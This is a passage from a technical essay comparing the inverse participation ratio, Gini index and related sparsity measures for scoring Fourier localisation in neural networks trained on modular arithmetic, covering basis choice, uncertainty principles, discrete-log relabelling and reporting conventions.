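The failure disappears if the Robin Hood transfer moves power instead of amplitude. Moving a share δ from pᵢ to a smaller pⱼ changes the sum of squared shares by −2δ(pᵢ − pⱼ − δ), which is negative for any transfer smaller than the gap. Power is also the more natural quantity to hold fixed here, because rotating to the Fourier basis preserves total power but not total amplitude. Hurley and Rickard call a representation sparse when a few coefficients contain most of its energy, which in signal processing means power, but their criteria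 operate on amplitudes.

### Should copying a vector change its score?

Hurley and Rickard defend Cloning by arguing that the score should converge as more coefficients are drawn from a fixed distribution. The Gini index converges to its value for that distribution. The IPR also converges, but to zero, because it falls as 1/N.

Researchers in other fields require the opposite of Cloning. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, compare a system of four states with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent with one in which each state has split into two equal halves. The sum of squared shares, which is the IPR formula, drops from 0.30 to 0.15, while the Gini index is 0.25 in both systems. They quote Hall and Tideman, who studied industrial concentration and argued that splitting every firm in two should halve the measure. Ecologists have a similar rule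 for diversity, called the replication principle. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) defines it as the requirement that m copies of every type multiply the diversity by m. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that all Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers of species, obey it. The participation number is the Hill number of order 2, with shares of power in place of shares of the population.

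Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is "an arguable criterion for certain applications". It is also irrelevant to comparisons between vectors of the same length.

Anyone who does want Cloning can get it by multiplying the IPR by N, which restores the missing factor in the kurtosis. The product is unchanged when a vector is joined to its copy, and it rises when zeros are appended. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, give a general result that covers this case. Their PQ Index is

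$$I_{p,q} = 1 - N^{\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{p}}\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert_p}{\lVert w\rVert_q}$$

and it passes all six criteria if p is at most 1 and q is greater than 1. For the IPR of amplitudes the corresponding norms are p = 2 and q = 4, which is why Robin Hood fails. If the entries of w are powers, the same calculation has p = 1 and q = 2, and the index becomes 1 − 1/√(N·IPR). N·IPR therefore passes every criterion as long as the criteria, too, refer to power.

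The Gini index is also not the only measure that passes all six criteria. Hurley and Rickard (2009), in the journal version of *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, list two that do, the Gini index and a ratio of the same kind as the PQ Index. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) constructs a family of measures from the differences between coefficients and shows that the Gini index is a member. Passing the six criteria is a weak reason to prefer the Gini index to a length-corrected IPR.

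### A count and a fraction

The more important difference is that the IPR reflects the number of active coefficients, while the Gini index reflects the fraction that are inactive. Suppose k of N coefficients are equal and the rest are zero. The IPR is then 1/k. The Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first N − k coefficients and then rises in a straight line, leaving a triangle of area k/(2N) beneath it, so the Gini index is 1 − k/N.

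| Active coefficients | Length | IPR | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Differences in vector length affect comparisons between networks. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) computes the Gini index of Fourier spectra for p = 53, 97 and 113. Five equal nonzero coefficients among p would have a Gini index of 0.906, 0.948 and 0.956, rising only because the vectors are longer. The IPR would be 0.2 each time, which makes it the better measure for this comparison. The Gini index is better for comparing layers of different widths that all use a tenth of their neurons, because it is the same for all of them while the IPR varies.

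Coefficients that are small but not zero have a similar effect. In another of Ray and Singer's examples, five units have 20 per cent each. Adding ten units with 0.1 per cent each leaves the original five with 19.8 per cent each. The sum of squared shares falls only from 0.200 to 0.196, but the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.66 because two-thirds of the units now have almost none of the total.

The choice of measure also affects the shape of a training curve. If the number of equal active frequencies falls from 100 to 50 in a vector of 100, the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.5, while the IPR rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. When the number falls from four to two, the IPR doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, while the Gini index rises only from 0.96 to 0.98. Hurley and Rickard saw this pattern when they filled vectors with zeros and ones and gradually increased the probability of a zero. κ₄ stayed low for most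 of the range and rose sharply near the end. An abrupt rise in the IPR during training is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in the network, since a steady loss of frequencies would also produce one.

### Opposite rankings

The two measures can also disagree about which of two vectors of the same length is more concentrated. A peaked vector of 100 coefficients, in which one has half the power and the other 99 share the rest equally, has an IPR of 0.25. A vector of 100 independent Gaussian random numbers typically has an IPR of about 0.03. The peaked vector is therefore far more concentrated by IPR, but its Gini index, computed from amplitudes, is only 0.08, compared with about 0.41 for the random vector.

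Both results are correct. The IPR depends mainly on the peak, which is ten times as large as any other coefficient. The other 99 coefficients are identical, and a random pair includes the peak only about 2 per cent of the time, so the average difference between coefficients, on which the Gini index depends, is small. In the random vector, almost every pair differs, but no coefficient has a large share of the power.

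The Gini index and the IPR respond differently to a small transfer between coefficients. Moving a fraction δ of the total amplitude from the coefficient of rank i to that of rank j lowers the Gini index by 2δ(i − j)/N, however far apart the two amplitudes are, provided the order does not change. Moving a fraction δ of the power lowers the IPR by about 2δ(pᵢ − pⱼ), which depends on the sizes rather than the ranks. Sheng and colleagues show the same property geometrically. For three entries with a fixed sum, the graph of the Gini index consists of pieces of six planes, one for each possible order, whereas the graph of the PQ Index with p = 1 and q = 2 is a smooth surface.

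Economists explain such disagreements with Lorenz curves. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, if one curve lies above the other along its length, all inequality measures agree on which distribution is more unequal, provided they treat everyone alike, ignore the size of the population and the unit of currency, and fall when income is transferred from rich to poor. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the measure. The book compares two lists of six incomes with the same mean. The Gini index is higher for the first list (0.282 against 0.280), but an Atkinson measure based on the geometric mean is higher for the second (0.132 against 0.127). *Which inequality measure should be used?* adds that when the curves cross, the choice of measure reflects a judgement about what counts as a fair distribution.

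The power curves of the peaked and random vectors cross because the random vector is more unequal at the bottom and the peaked vector is more unequal at the top. The weaker half of the coefficients has about 25 per cent of the power in the peaked vector and 7 per cent in the random one. The weakest 99 coefficients have 50 per cent in the peaked vector and roughly 92 per cent in the random one.

Vectors with the same Gini index can have very different IPRs. A vector of fifty equal coefficients and fifty zeros has a Gini index of 0.50 and an IPR of 0.02. If one coefficient has 51 per cent of the total amplitude and 99 others share the rest equally, the Gini index is also 0.50, but the IPR is 0.98. Ray and Singer raise the same problem for shares of power among states, and observe that someone worried about monopoly would want a different ranking from someone worried about how little the smaller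 states have.

### The Gini index of amplitudes and of powers

The two measures disagree partly because the IPR uses shares of power, while the Gini values in the example come from amplitudes. The Gini index can also be computed from powers, since its formula accepts any non-negative numbers. Squaring the amplitudes increases the ratios between them, which raises the index unless all the non-zero amplitudes are equal. For the vector (4, 2, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose IPR is 0.4624, the Gini index is 0.625 from amplitudes and 0.725 from powers.

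For some vectors the increase is much larger.

| Vector of 100 coefficients | IPR | Gini of amplitudes | Gini of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal, the rest zero | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One with 50% of the power, the rest equal | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| One with 70% of the power, the rest equal | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian random numbers (typical) | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

When the peak holds half the power, the peaked vector still ranks below random noise even if the Gini index is computed from powers, so the conflict remains. When the peak holds 70 per cent of the power, the vector ranks above noise if the index is computed from powers, but well below it if computed from amplitudes. Two papers could therefore report opposite conclusions about the same weights, both using "the Gini index".

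Faint noise is the more common problem in practice. Consider a vector of 113 Fourier coefficients, five of them equal and the rest zero. Its Gini index is 0.96 and its IPR is 0.20. Suppose Gaussian noise in the other 108 coefficients now takes 5 per cent of the power. Because it is spread over so many coefficients, the noise has 46 per cent of the total amplitude. The Gini index of amplitudes falls to about 0.68, while the Gini index of powers is still 0.94 and the IPR is 0.18. The amplitude version's sensitivity to faint noise is a drawback when the aim is to detect a few dominant frequencies, but it would help someone who wanted to watch the noise fade in the last stages of training.

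The Gini index is nevertheless usually computed from amplitudes. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* applies it to absolute activations in the last hidden state of language models, and *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* applies it to the absolute activations of reinforcement-learning agents. *Learning optimal wavelet bases using a neural network approach* (Søgaard, 2017) uses the Gini index of absolute coefficients as a training objective. The index is not differentiable where two coefficients swap places in the order, but gradient descent works well enough on either side of these points. *Multipartite quantum systems* instead computes the index from probabilities, which in quantum mechanics are squared amplitudes.

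### The Hoyer measure and entropy

Hoyer proposed another common measure in 2004:

$$\mathrm{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \lVert c\rVert_1 / \lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

The Hoyer measure is 0 if all amplitudes are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero, whatever the vector's length N. The square of the ratio ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂ is a participation number computed from shares of amplitude instead of power. The Hoyer measure is therefore closely related to the IPR, although it gives more weight to small coefficients. With k equal non-zero coefficients it is (√N − √k)/(√N − 1), which depends on both k and N. In Hurley and Rickard's comparison it fails only the Cloning criterion, so for vectors of a fixed length it satisfies as many criteria as the Gini index. It is nearly the same for the peaked vector with half its power in one coefficient (0.25) as for Gaussian noise (0.22).

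For the same peaked vector, Shannon entropy gives an effective number of coefficients of about 20, compared with a participation number of 4. For Gaussian noise it gives about 49, so entropy and the IPR both rank the peaked vector as more concentrated. Hurley and Rickard's table lists Shannon entropy as failing all six criteria, but the formula they print satisfies Scaling, because it uses shares of power, which do not change when the vector is rescaled. With the sign reversed, so that higher means more concentrated, entropy passes and fails the same criteria as the IPR when transfers are in power.

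### Which question each measure answers

The IPR and the participation number measure how many coefficients a vector is effectively spread over. This number is directly useful in pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. Diao and colleagues use their PQ Index to derive a lower bound on how many weights to keep. With p = 1, q = 2 and no allowance for the deleted weights, the bound is (Σ|w|)²/Σw², the participation number computed from amplitudes. They point out that the Gini index has no such implication for how much to prune.

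The Gini index measures how unequal the coefficients are across the whole vector, including the small ones. This can differ from measuring how many coefficients share the total, as one of Ray and Singer's examples shows. A nation has 90 per cent of the military aircraft in a group of three, and its share stays the same when two more nations join. Military power is now more unequal, since 90 per cent belongs to a fifth of the members instead of a third. If the members were firms in a market, an economist could reasonably say that concentration had fallen because there were more competitors. With the remaining 10 per cent split evenly among the other members, the Gini index rises from 0.57 to 0.70, while the sum of squared shares falls slightly, from 0.815 to 0.813.

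For a neuron in a modular addition network, we usually want to know how many frequencies its weights contain, and the IPR in the Fourier basis is a closer measure of this than the Gini index. The Gini index suits comparisons between layers of different widths, where the fraction of neurons in use matters more than the number.

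## How the choice of basis decides the score

Both measures are calculated from a vector's coefficients, so their scores change with the basis even though the vector stays the same. The earlier example (6, 2) becomes (5.66, 2.83) when written along the diagonal directions. The sum of squares is unchanged, but the sum of fourth powers falls from 1,312 to 1,088, so the inverse participation ratio (IPR) falls from 0.82 to 0.68. The Gini index of the amplitudes falls from 0.25 to 0.17 because the larger amplitude has shrunk and the smaller one has grown.

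Other rotations change the scores more. If the first axis points along the vector, the coefficients are 6.32 and 0, which gives an IPR of 1 and a Gini index of 0.5, the highest possible values for two coefficients. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees from there gives both coefficients a magnitude of 4.47 and reduces both scores to their minimum. In any number of dimensions, every vector has the highest possible score in some basis and the lowest in another. A score is therefore informative only if the basis was determined by something other than the score.

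Neither score depends on the order of the coefficients, but reordering the positions before a Fourier transform can change both scores, because the transform depends on the order of its inputs.

### The uncertainty principle

The cosine and the spike were each concentrated in one basis and spread out in the other. No vector can be highly concentrated in both bases. *The uncertainty principle* (2020) surveys the many theorems that express this idea using different measures of concentration.

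The simplest version of the uncertainty principle counts non-zero coefficients. If a vector of length N has S non-zero entries and its Fourier transform has T, then ST ≥ N. Tao gives a short proof in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*. Suppose the vector has total power E. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum of only S non-zero terms divided by √N, so its power is at most SE/N. The T non-zero Fourier coefficients share a total power of E, so the strongest has power at least E/T. Therefore E/T ≤ SE/N, which gives ST ≥ N.

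A spike, a pure wave and an evenly spaced comb all reach this limit exactly. An example of a comb is a vector of length 8 with ones at positions 0 and 4, which has four non-zero frequencies. *Uncertainty principles as forcing mechanisms* (2026) proves that any vector whose product is close enough to N must be close to one of these forms, up to a shift in position or frequency. If N is a prime p, no such combs exist, and Tao proves the stronger result that S + T is at least p + 1. With p = 113, a vector made of five cosines, or ten complex exponentials, is non-zero in at least 104 positions.

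Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so an inequality for the IPR is more useful. Wu, Yu and Mølmer (2008), in *Entropic uncertainty relation for mutually unbiased bases*, consider bases in which every direction of one has equal power along every direction of the other. The position and Fourier bases are such a pair, and for a single vector the theorem becomes

$$\mathrm{IPR}_{\text{position}} + \mathrm{IPR}_{\text{Fourier}} \le 1 + \frac{1}{N}$$

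A neuron with a Fourier IPR of 0.9 therefore has a position IPR of at most 0.1 + 1/N. The inequality allows middling scores in both bases. Vourdas (2020), in *Uncertainty relations in terms of the Gini index for finite quantum systems*, works through the sum of a spike and a constant vector of the same power. At N = 113, this sum has 55 per cent of its power at one position and 55 per cent at one frequency, which gives an IPR of about 0.30 in each basis. Vourdas also proves that the Gini index of powers cannot come close to its maximum in both bases at once, but does not determine the exact limit.

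These theorems set only upper limits. A vector can score low in both bases, and it can do so without being random.

### A perfect pattern with the lowest possible score

The task n² + m² mod p is the clearest case. Gromov obtained exact weights for it by replacing each input number with its square in the solution for modular addition. A neuron with frequency k then has first-layer weights cos(2πkn²/p + φ), where φ is a phase. A network with these weights is correct on every input.

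The calculation is simplest with the complex wave x_n = exp(2πikn²/p), where p is an odd prime that does not divide k. Multiplying its Fourier coefficient at frequency ν by the complex conjugate gives the power:

$$|X_\nu|^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{m=0}^{p-1}\sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{2\pi i\,[k(n^2-m^2)-\nu(n-m)]/p}$$

Now write n as m + d. Then n² − m² is 2md + d², and the double sum separates:

$$|X_\nu|^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{d=0}^{p-1} e^{2\pi i\,(kd^2-\nu d)/p}\;\sum_{m=0}^{p-1} e^{2\pi i\,(2kd)m/p}$$

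The inner sum adds up the values of a wave that completes 2kd cycles over the p positions. These values cancel unless 2kd is a multiple of p, in which case every term is 1 and the sum is p. Since p is an odd prime and does not divide k, this happens only at d = 0. The outer sum then has a single surviving term, and |X_ν|² = 1 at every frequency. (Number theorists know the sum behind X_ν as a quadratic Gauss sum.)

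The total power is p, so every frequency has a share of 1/p. The IPR is therefore 1/p, its minimum, and the Gini index is 0. The position basis gives the same scores because every x_n has amplitude 1. A fully structured solution can therefore have the most delocalised scores possible in both bases.

The real cosines that Gromov's network uses score about 3/(2p), or 0.013 for p = 113, while a random real vector scores about 2/p, or 0.018, in the basis of complex exponentials. If training turned random weights into exactly these cosines, the Fourier IPR would fall as the network learned the task.

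Relabelling the inputs reveals the pattern. With p = 7, k = 1 and φ = 0, the weights are:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² mod 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |

The weights lie on one cycle of a cosine when plotted against n² instead of n, but only the labels 0, 1, 2 and 4 occur because n and −n have the same square. To take a Fourier transform over the new labels, one can add the weights that share a label and put zeros at the labels that never occur. For the complex wave, frequency k then has power p and every other frequency has power 1. At p = 113 the IPR rises from 0.009 to 0.25, and the empty labels keep it from reaching 1.

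Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained transformers on a² + b² modulo 97. The embedding used all frequencies, mainly through cosines, while the outgoing weights concentrated on a few. Gromov's formula has the same features. Its outgoing weights are ordinary waves. Its first-layer weights are the same for n and −n, so as a function of the input n they contain no sines.

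### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Gromov had no exact weights for modular multiplication in 2023. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives them by relabelling each nonzero number with its discrete logarithm. For any prime p, there is a number g whose powers modulo p run through all of 1 to p − 1 before repeating, and the discrete logarithm of n is the power of g that equals n modulo p. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, so multiplication modulo p becomes addition modulo p − 1. The number 0 has no logarithm, so the exact solution handles it with a separate neuron.

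For p = 7, we can take g = 3, whose successive powers modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The last row of the table gives a wave that completes one cycle over the six logarithms.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Weight | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we add their logarithms to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 is also 6 modulo 7.

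The weights zigzag in numerical order, but in logarithm order they are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is a single cosine with an IPR of 0.5. The ordinary Fourier transform, with a zero weight for n = 0, gives an IPR of 0.25. The gap widens as p grows, because the ordinary IPR is about 1.5/(p − 1) while the IPR in logarithm order stays at 0.5. At p = 113, the ordinary IPR is about 0.013.

The cause is again a flat spectrum. The complex wave exp(2πik log(n)/(p − 1)), with k not divisible by p − 1, has equal power at all p − 1 non-zero frequencies of the ordinary transform. Moving from frequency 1 to frequency ν is equivalent to replacing n by n/ν in the wave, which subtracts a constant from every logarithm. This changes the coefficient's phase but not its amplitude. The choice of g does not affect the score in logarithm order, since another valid g only renumbers the frequencies.

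Studies of trained networks reached different conclusions depending on the order they used. Furuta and colleagues applied the ordinary transform to transformers that had learned multiplication modulo 97, and found that the embedding used every frequency about equally. The fraction of sine and cosine components more than half as strong as the strongest stayed at 1.0 throughout training, even though the network learned the task. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication needs all the frequencies. *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, also using p = 97, put the weights of a two-layer network in logarithm order before applying the transform, and found that the average IPR rose steadily during training.

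Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, compared both orders on one transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113.

| | Numerical order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen labels the second row "Inverse Participation Ratio", but the IPR cannot exceed 1, so these must be participation numbers. The corresponding IPRs are 0.019 and 0.24. A perfectly even spread over the 56 distinct frequencies would give a participation number of 56, which is close to 52.7. Nguyen attributes the "dense" reading of multiplication to both Furuta and colleagues and *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had already reordered the weights.

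In follow-up runs, Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies in logarithm order for each of ten primes. At p = 113, about 80 per cent of random seeds led to this solution. It is unclear what the other networks learned, and their weights may be concentrated in another basis.

### Group tasks

The integers modulo p form a group under addition, meaning that the operation is associative, one element changes nothing, and every element can be undone. The numbers 1 to p − 1 form another group under multiplication modulo p. The order of the two inputs does not matter in either group, but it does for the permutations of three objects. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Ordinary waves cannot capture this difference because their values are numbers, which give the same product in either order.

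A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of axes splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are 1 × 1 matrices, the complex exponentials of the Fourier basis. The group of six permutations of three objects has two irreducible representations of size 1 and one of size 2. The first two contribute one coefficient each and the third contributes four, for a total of six, the same as the number of permutations.

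Those four coefficients depend on an arbitrary choice of axes for the 2 × 2 matrices. The same vector could have an IPR of 1 with one choice and 0.25 with another. Adding up the power within each representation before computing the IPR removes this ambiguity, but it also raises the IPR expected by chance, because larger representations have more coefficients and so collect more of a random vector's power. The average IPR of a random vector is about 0.63 over the six permutations and about 0.23 over the 120 permutations of five objects, which Power and colleagues used as a task. An IPR of 0.3 would be striking for addition modulo 113 but means little for either set of permutations.

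He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, give theoretical grounds for using this basis. They prove that, from almost any random start, each neuron in an idealised two-layer network converges to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The neuron's matrix of coefficients in that representation also becomes rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. The result covers every finite group, but it assumes a squaring activation function and training on the complete table of answers, so it does not address generalisation to unseen examples.

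### Where a basis comes from

The bases so far came from the symmetry of the task, which an analyst can work out before looking at the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* addresses how far this approach reaches with the conjecture that networks can generalise on a modular task if it has the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)), where g₁, g₂ and h each relabel a single number. Multiplication and n² + m² both have this form. Furuta and colleagues tried n² + nm + m², which they could not factor into sums or differences of the inputs, and found neither a sparse embedding nor late generalisation. A low score on such a task may mean the network learned no general rule, rather than that the analyst picked the wrong basis.

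The architecture can also single out a basis. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each neuron separately, replacing negative values with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, the individual neurons are meaningful directions. Where a network applies only matrices, one matrix can introduce a rotation and the next can undo it without affecting the output, so the original axes are not special. This distinction matters for language models, whose layers include both vectors with a basis singled out by the architecture and vectors without one.

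A third option is to compute the basis from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, puts as much of the average power as possible into the first few coefficients, so scoring the same vectors in its basis favours concentration. In the extreme case of a single vector, with no mean subtracted, the first principal direction is that of the vector itself, so the IPR is 1.

Finally, one can search for the basis that gives the highest score. Søgaard did this for wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of a signal, using the Gini index as the score. The search adjusts only a small set of filter coefficients, which generate the whole basis. For signals of length 8, an unconstrained network of the same shape would have 84 free weights, while the wavelet network can have as few as two. The search also fits one basis to many signals instead of a separate basis to each. Both restrictions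 limit how far the search can raise the score by chance.

### Searching for concentration inflates the score

General-purpose search methods have far more freedom to choose the basis. Varimax, a technique from factor analysis, rotates the axes to make the squared coefficients as uneven as possible. Its objective is a sum of fourth powers, like the numerator of the IPR, with a correction that discourages solutions in which all the vectors concentrate on the same axis. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the data are least normally distributed, often using kurtosis, which also depends on fourth powers. A high IPR in a basis found by either method is therefore partly a result of the search.

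Fitting the basis to the vectors can produce a high IPR even when the vectors have no structure. For example, 100 random Gaussian vectors with 100 entries each typically have an IPR of 0.03 apiece. Suppose the basis is instead the set of 100 perpendicular axes closest to the vectors, with each vector paired with its own axis. By a standard result for random matrices, each vector's component along its axis is then about 85 per cent of its length. That component holds 72 per cent of the vector's power, and the IPR rises to about 0.52. This is possible because a rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 adjustable angles, while the vectors have only 10,000 entries between them.

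Using more vectors reduces the effect of the choice of basis on the average IPR, but slowly. With 1,000 random vectors, aligning the axes with 100 of them still raises the average from 0.03 to about 0.08.

An analyst can detect this kind of inflation by searching for a basis using half the neurons, then scoring the other half in it. In the random example, the held-out vectors would score 0.03 again. If the neurons share a real set of preferred directions, the held-out half should also score well above chance.

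Running the same search on random vectors measures the inflation, if the random set matches the real one in number, length and dimension. Nguyen's embedding matrix has an effective rank of 10.3 out of a possible 112, so its vectors lie mostly within about ten dimensions. Random vectors confined to ten dimensions have an average IPR of 0.25 in any basis that includes ten perpendicular directions spanning that space. Random vectors spread over all 112 dimensions average only 0.026 in a fixed basis, so using them as the control would make low dimension look like localisation.

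Trying several standard bases and reporting the best score is also a search, but it usually inflates the score only slightly. For a random vector of 113 entries, choosing the best of a dozen unrelated bases would raise the IPR only from about 0.026 to 0.03. An analyst who tries the ordinary Fourier basis and then logarithm order has little to correct for, especially if the score rises as much as it did for Nguyen.

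### Does the analyst need to know the answer first?

A sceptic could object that the method is circular. Logarithm order gives a high score for multiplication, but only someone who already suspected that the network uses logarithms would try it. Anyone without that suspicion could not tell from a low score whether the network is unstructured or the basis is unsuitable.

The second point is correct, because the weights for n² + m² solve the task perfectly despite having a minimal score in two natural bases. The first point goes too far, because we can know a task's symmetry without knowing what a network learned. We would not expect a network that had only memorised the multiplication table to score highly in logarithm order. The choice of basis also does not determine which of the 56 frequencies the network uses. A further check is to score the same weights in a scrambled basis.

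Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reply more directly by deriving the basis from the training data. They point out that earlier theory presupposed that Fourier waves were relevant by expanding the weights in them from the outset. They start instead from the gradient descent equations when all the weights are small. The leading terms depend on simple statistics of the training set, which they call probability signatures. One is the probability of each combination of second number y and answer z, given that the first number is x.

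For modular addition, z is always y + x, so the table of these probabilities is a shift by x places. All p shifts have the same eigenvectors. If a shift by one place multiplies a vector by ω, then each entry is ω times the one before it. After p steps the entries must return to their starting value, so ωᵖ = 1. Only the waves of the Fourier basis satisfy this.

In that basis the equations for different frequencies separate. Let u, v and w be a neuron's Fourier coefficients at a non-zero frequency r for the first input, the second input and the output. Then

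$$\frac{du_r}{dt} \approx C\,w_r\,\overline{v_r} - \lambda u_r$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate, C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v and w have the same form. Each coefficient grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts with a favourable combination of sizes and phases pulls away from the rest. Weight decay shrinks neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. The theory thus predicts Fourier localisation without anyone inspecting a trained network.

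Wang and colleagues then applied the method to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. Its shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard basis, whose vectors have entries of equal size and varying sign. As predicted, neurons with more than 70 per cent of a weight vector's power in one Hadamard coefficient appeared and grew in the trained network. Wang and colleagues report this largest share instead of the IPR, but a share above 0.7 guarantees an IPR above 0.49.

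The evidence for the underlying equations is good but limited. The approximate gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true one, where 1 means the same direction. In a test with p = 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of those. However, there are only three distinct non-zero frequencies when p = 7, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

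The method also needs signatures that share a full set of eigenvectors. Multiplication meets this condition once 0 is left out. Its eigenvectors are the waves in logarithm order, so the method would have found that basis without anyone thinking of logarithms. The task n² + m² fails the condition, because matrices that share a full set of eigenvectors give the same result whichever is applied first. Applying the operation to y with first input a and then with b gives (y² + a²)² + b², and swapping a and b generally changes the answer. The method therefore does not produce the relabelling by n² that this task needs.

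## From a weight matrix to one score

For modular addition with p = 113, a layer of 512 neurons has a table of weights with 512 rows and 113 columns for each of the two inputs. To turn these weights into one score, an analyst who has chosen the Fourier basis still has to pick a form of the Fourier transform, decide whether to score the rows separately or combine them first, and decide how to handle rows that are almost zero. The choice of transform alone can change a neuron's inverse participation ratio (IPR) by a factor of two.

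### Three scores for a pure wave

Suppose a neuron's weights form the pure wave cos(2πkn/p + φ), with k cycles and phase φ.

As with the eight-entry cosine earlier, the full complex transform splits the power equally between frequency k and its mirror image p − k, so the IPR is 1/2 whatever the phase.

A basis of separate sines and cosines splits the wave differently. The cosine's share of the power is cos²φ and the sine's is sin²φ, which gives

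$$\mathrm{IPR} = \cos^4\varphi + \sin^4\varphi = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos 4\varphi$$

The score lies between 1/2 and 1, and averages 3/4 if all phases are equally likely. Numbering the inputs from 1 instead of 0 shifts the phase, which can change the score.

Merging the power at each frequency first gives every pure wave a score of 1.

The three conventions are also related for mixtures of waves. If p is odd and the constant component (the average of the weights) has been removed, the complex score is exactly half the merged score. The sine-and-cosine score is three-quarters of the merged score on average over phases.

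| Weights, p = 113 | Complex | Sines and cosines (average) | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Five equal frequencies | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.035 |

The columns are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, so a reader who knows the convention can convert a published average.

### Which convention the studies use

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a basis with a constant vector and a separate sine and cosine for each frequency. The study finds that the phases of trained neurons are spread evenly, so a layer of perfect waves would have an average score of about 0.75. It also finds that a neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. A neuron with an input phase of 45 degrees therefore scores 0.5 on its input weights and 1 on its output weights, although both are pure waves.

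*Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the IPR of its exact cosine solution as 1. Because the phases in that solution are random, getting this value requires merging frequencies or using a transform that keeps only one of each mirror pair. For multiplication, the paper prints a different IPR formula for the first-layer weights, with the sum of the amplitudes in the denominator. This is probably a misprint, since the paper uses the usual formula for the outgoing weights.

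Doshi and colleagues give the range of the IPR as 1/p to 1 but do not specify how they treat mirror pairs, so their pure waves could score either 0.5 or 1.

The convention is also uncertain in *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025), which reports mean IPRs of 0.43 for networks that grokked and 0.53 for networks that learned steadily. It attributes values near 1/2 to each neuron using the sine and cosine of one frequency. Random phases would give 0.75 in that basis, so the mirror pairs of a complex transform are a better explanation. But they do not fully account for 0.53, because in a complex transform of odd length, a real vector scores above 0.5 only if more than two-thirds of its power is in the constant component.

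For input weights, the formula in Manning-Coe and colleagues uses a single vector of length 2p, which joins the weights for both numbers end to end. The score therefore depends on the relative phase of the two waves. If they have the same phase, they continue smoothly across the join and the complex score is still 0.5. If their phases are opposite, the power spreads over frequencies that fit the joined vector but not the vector for either number alone, and the score falls to about 0.17. With unrelated phases, the average is 0.25. Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem by transforming the weights for each number separately.

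The Gini index is much less sensitive to these conventions because it does not change when every entry is duplicated. For example, if five of 56 frequencies have equal values and the rest are zero, the index is 0.91. It is still 0.91 if each frequency is counted as two mirror coefficients, which makes ten equal values out of 112.

### Averaging neurons or pooling them

Doshi and colleagues compute the IPR of each of a neuron's three weight vectors, average the three scores, and then average over neurons.

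Nanda and colleagues combine the rows before computing a score. They Fourier transform the embedding matrix along its input axis, then take the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) across the 128 internal coordinates for each Fourier component. This gives one list of norms for the whole matrix, and they compute the Gini index of that list.

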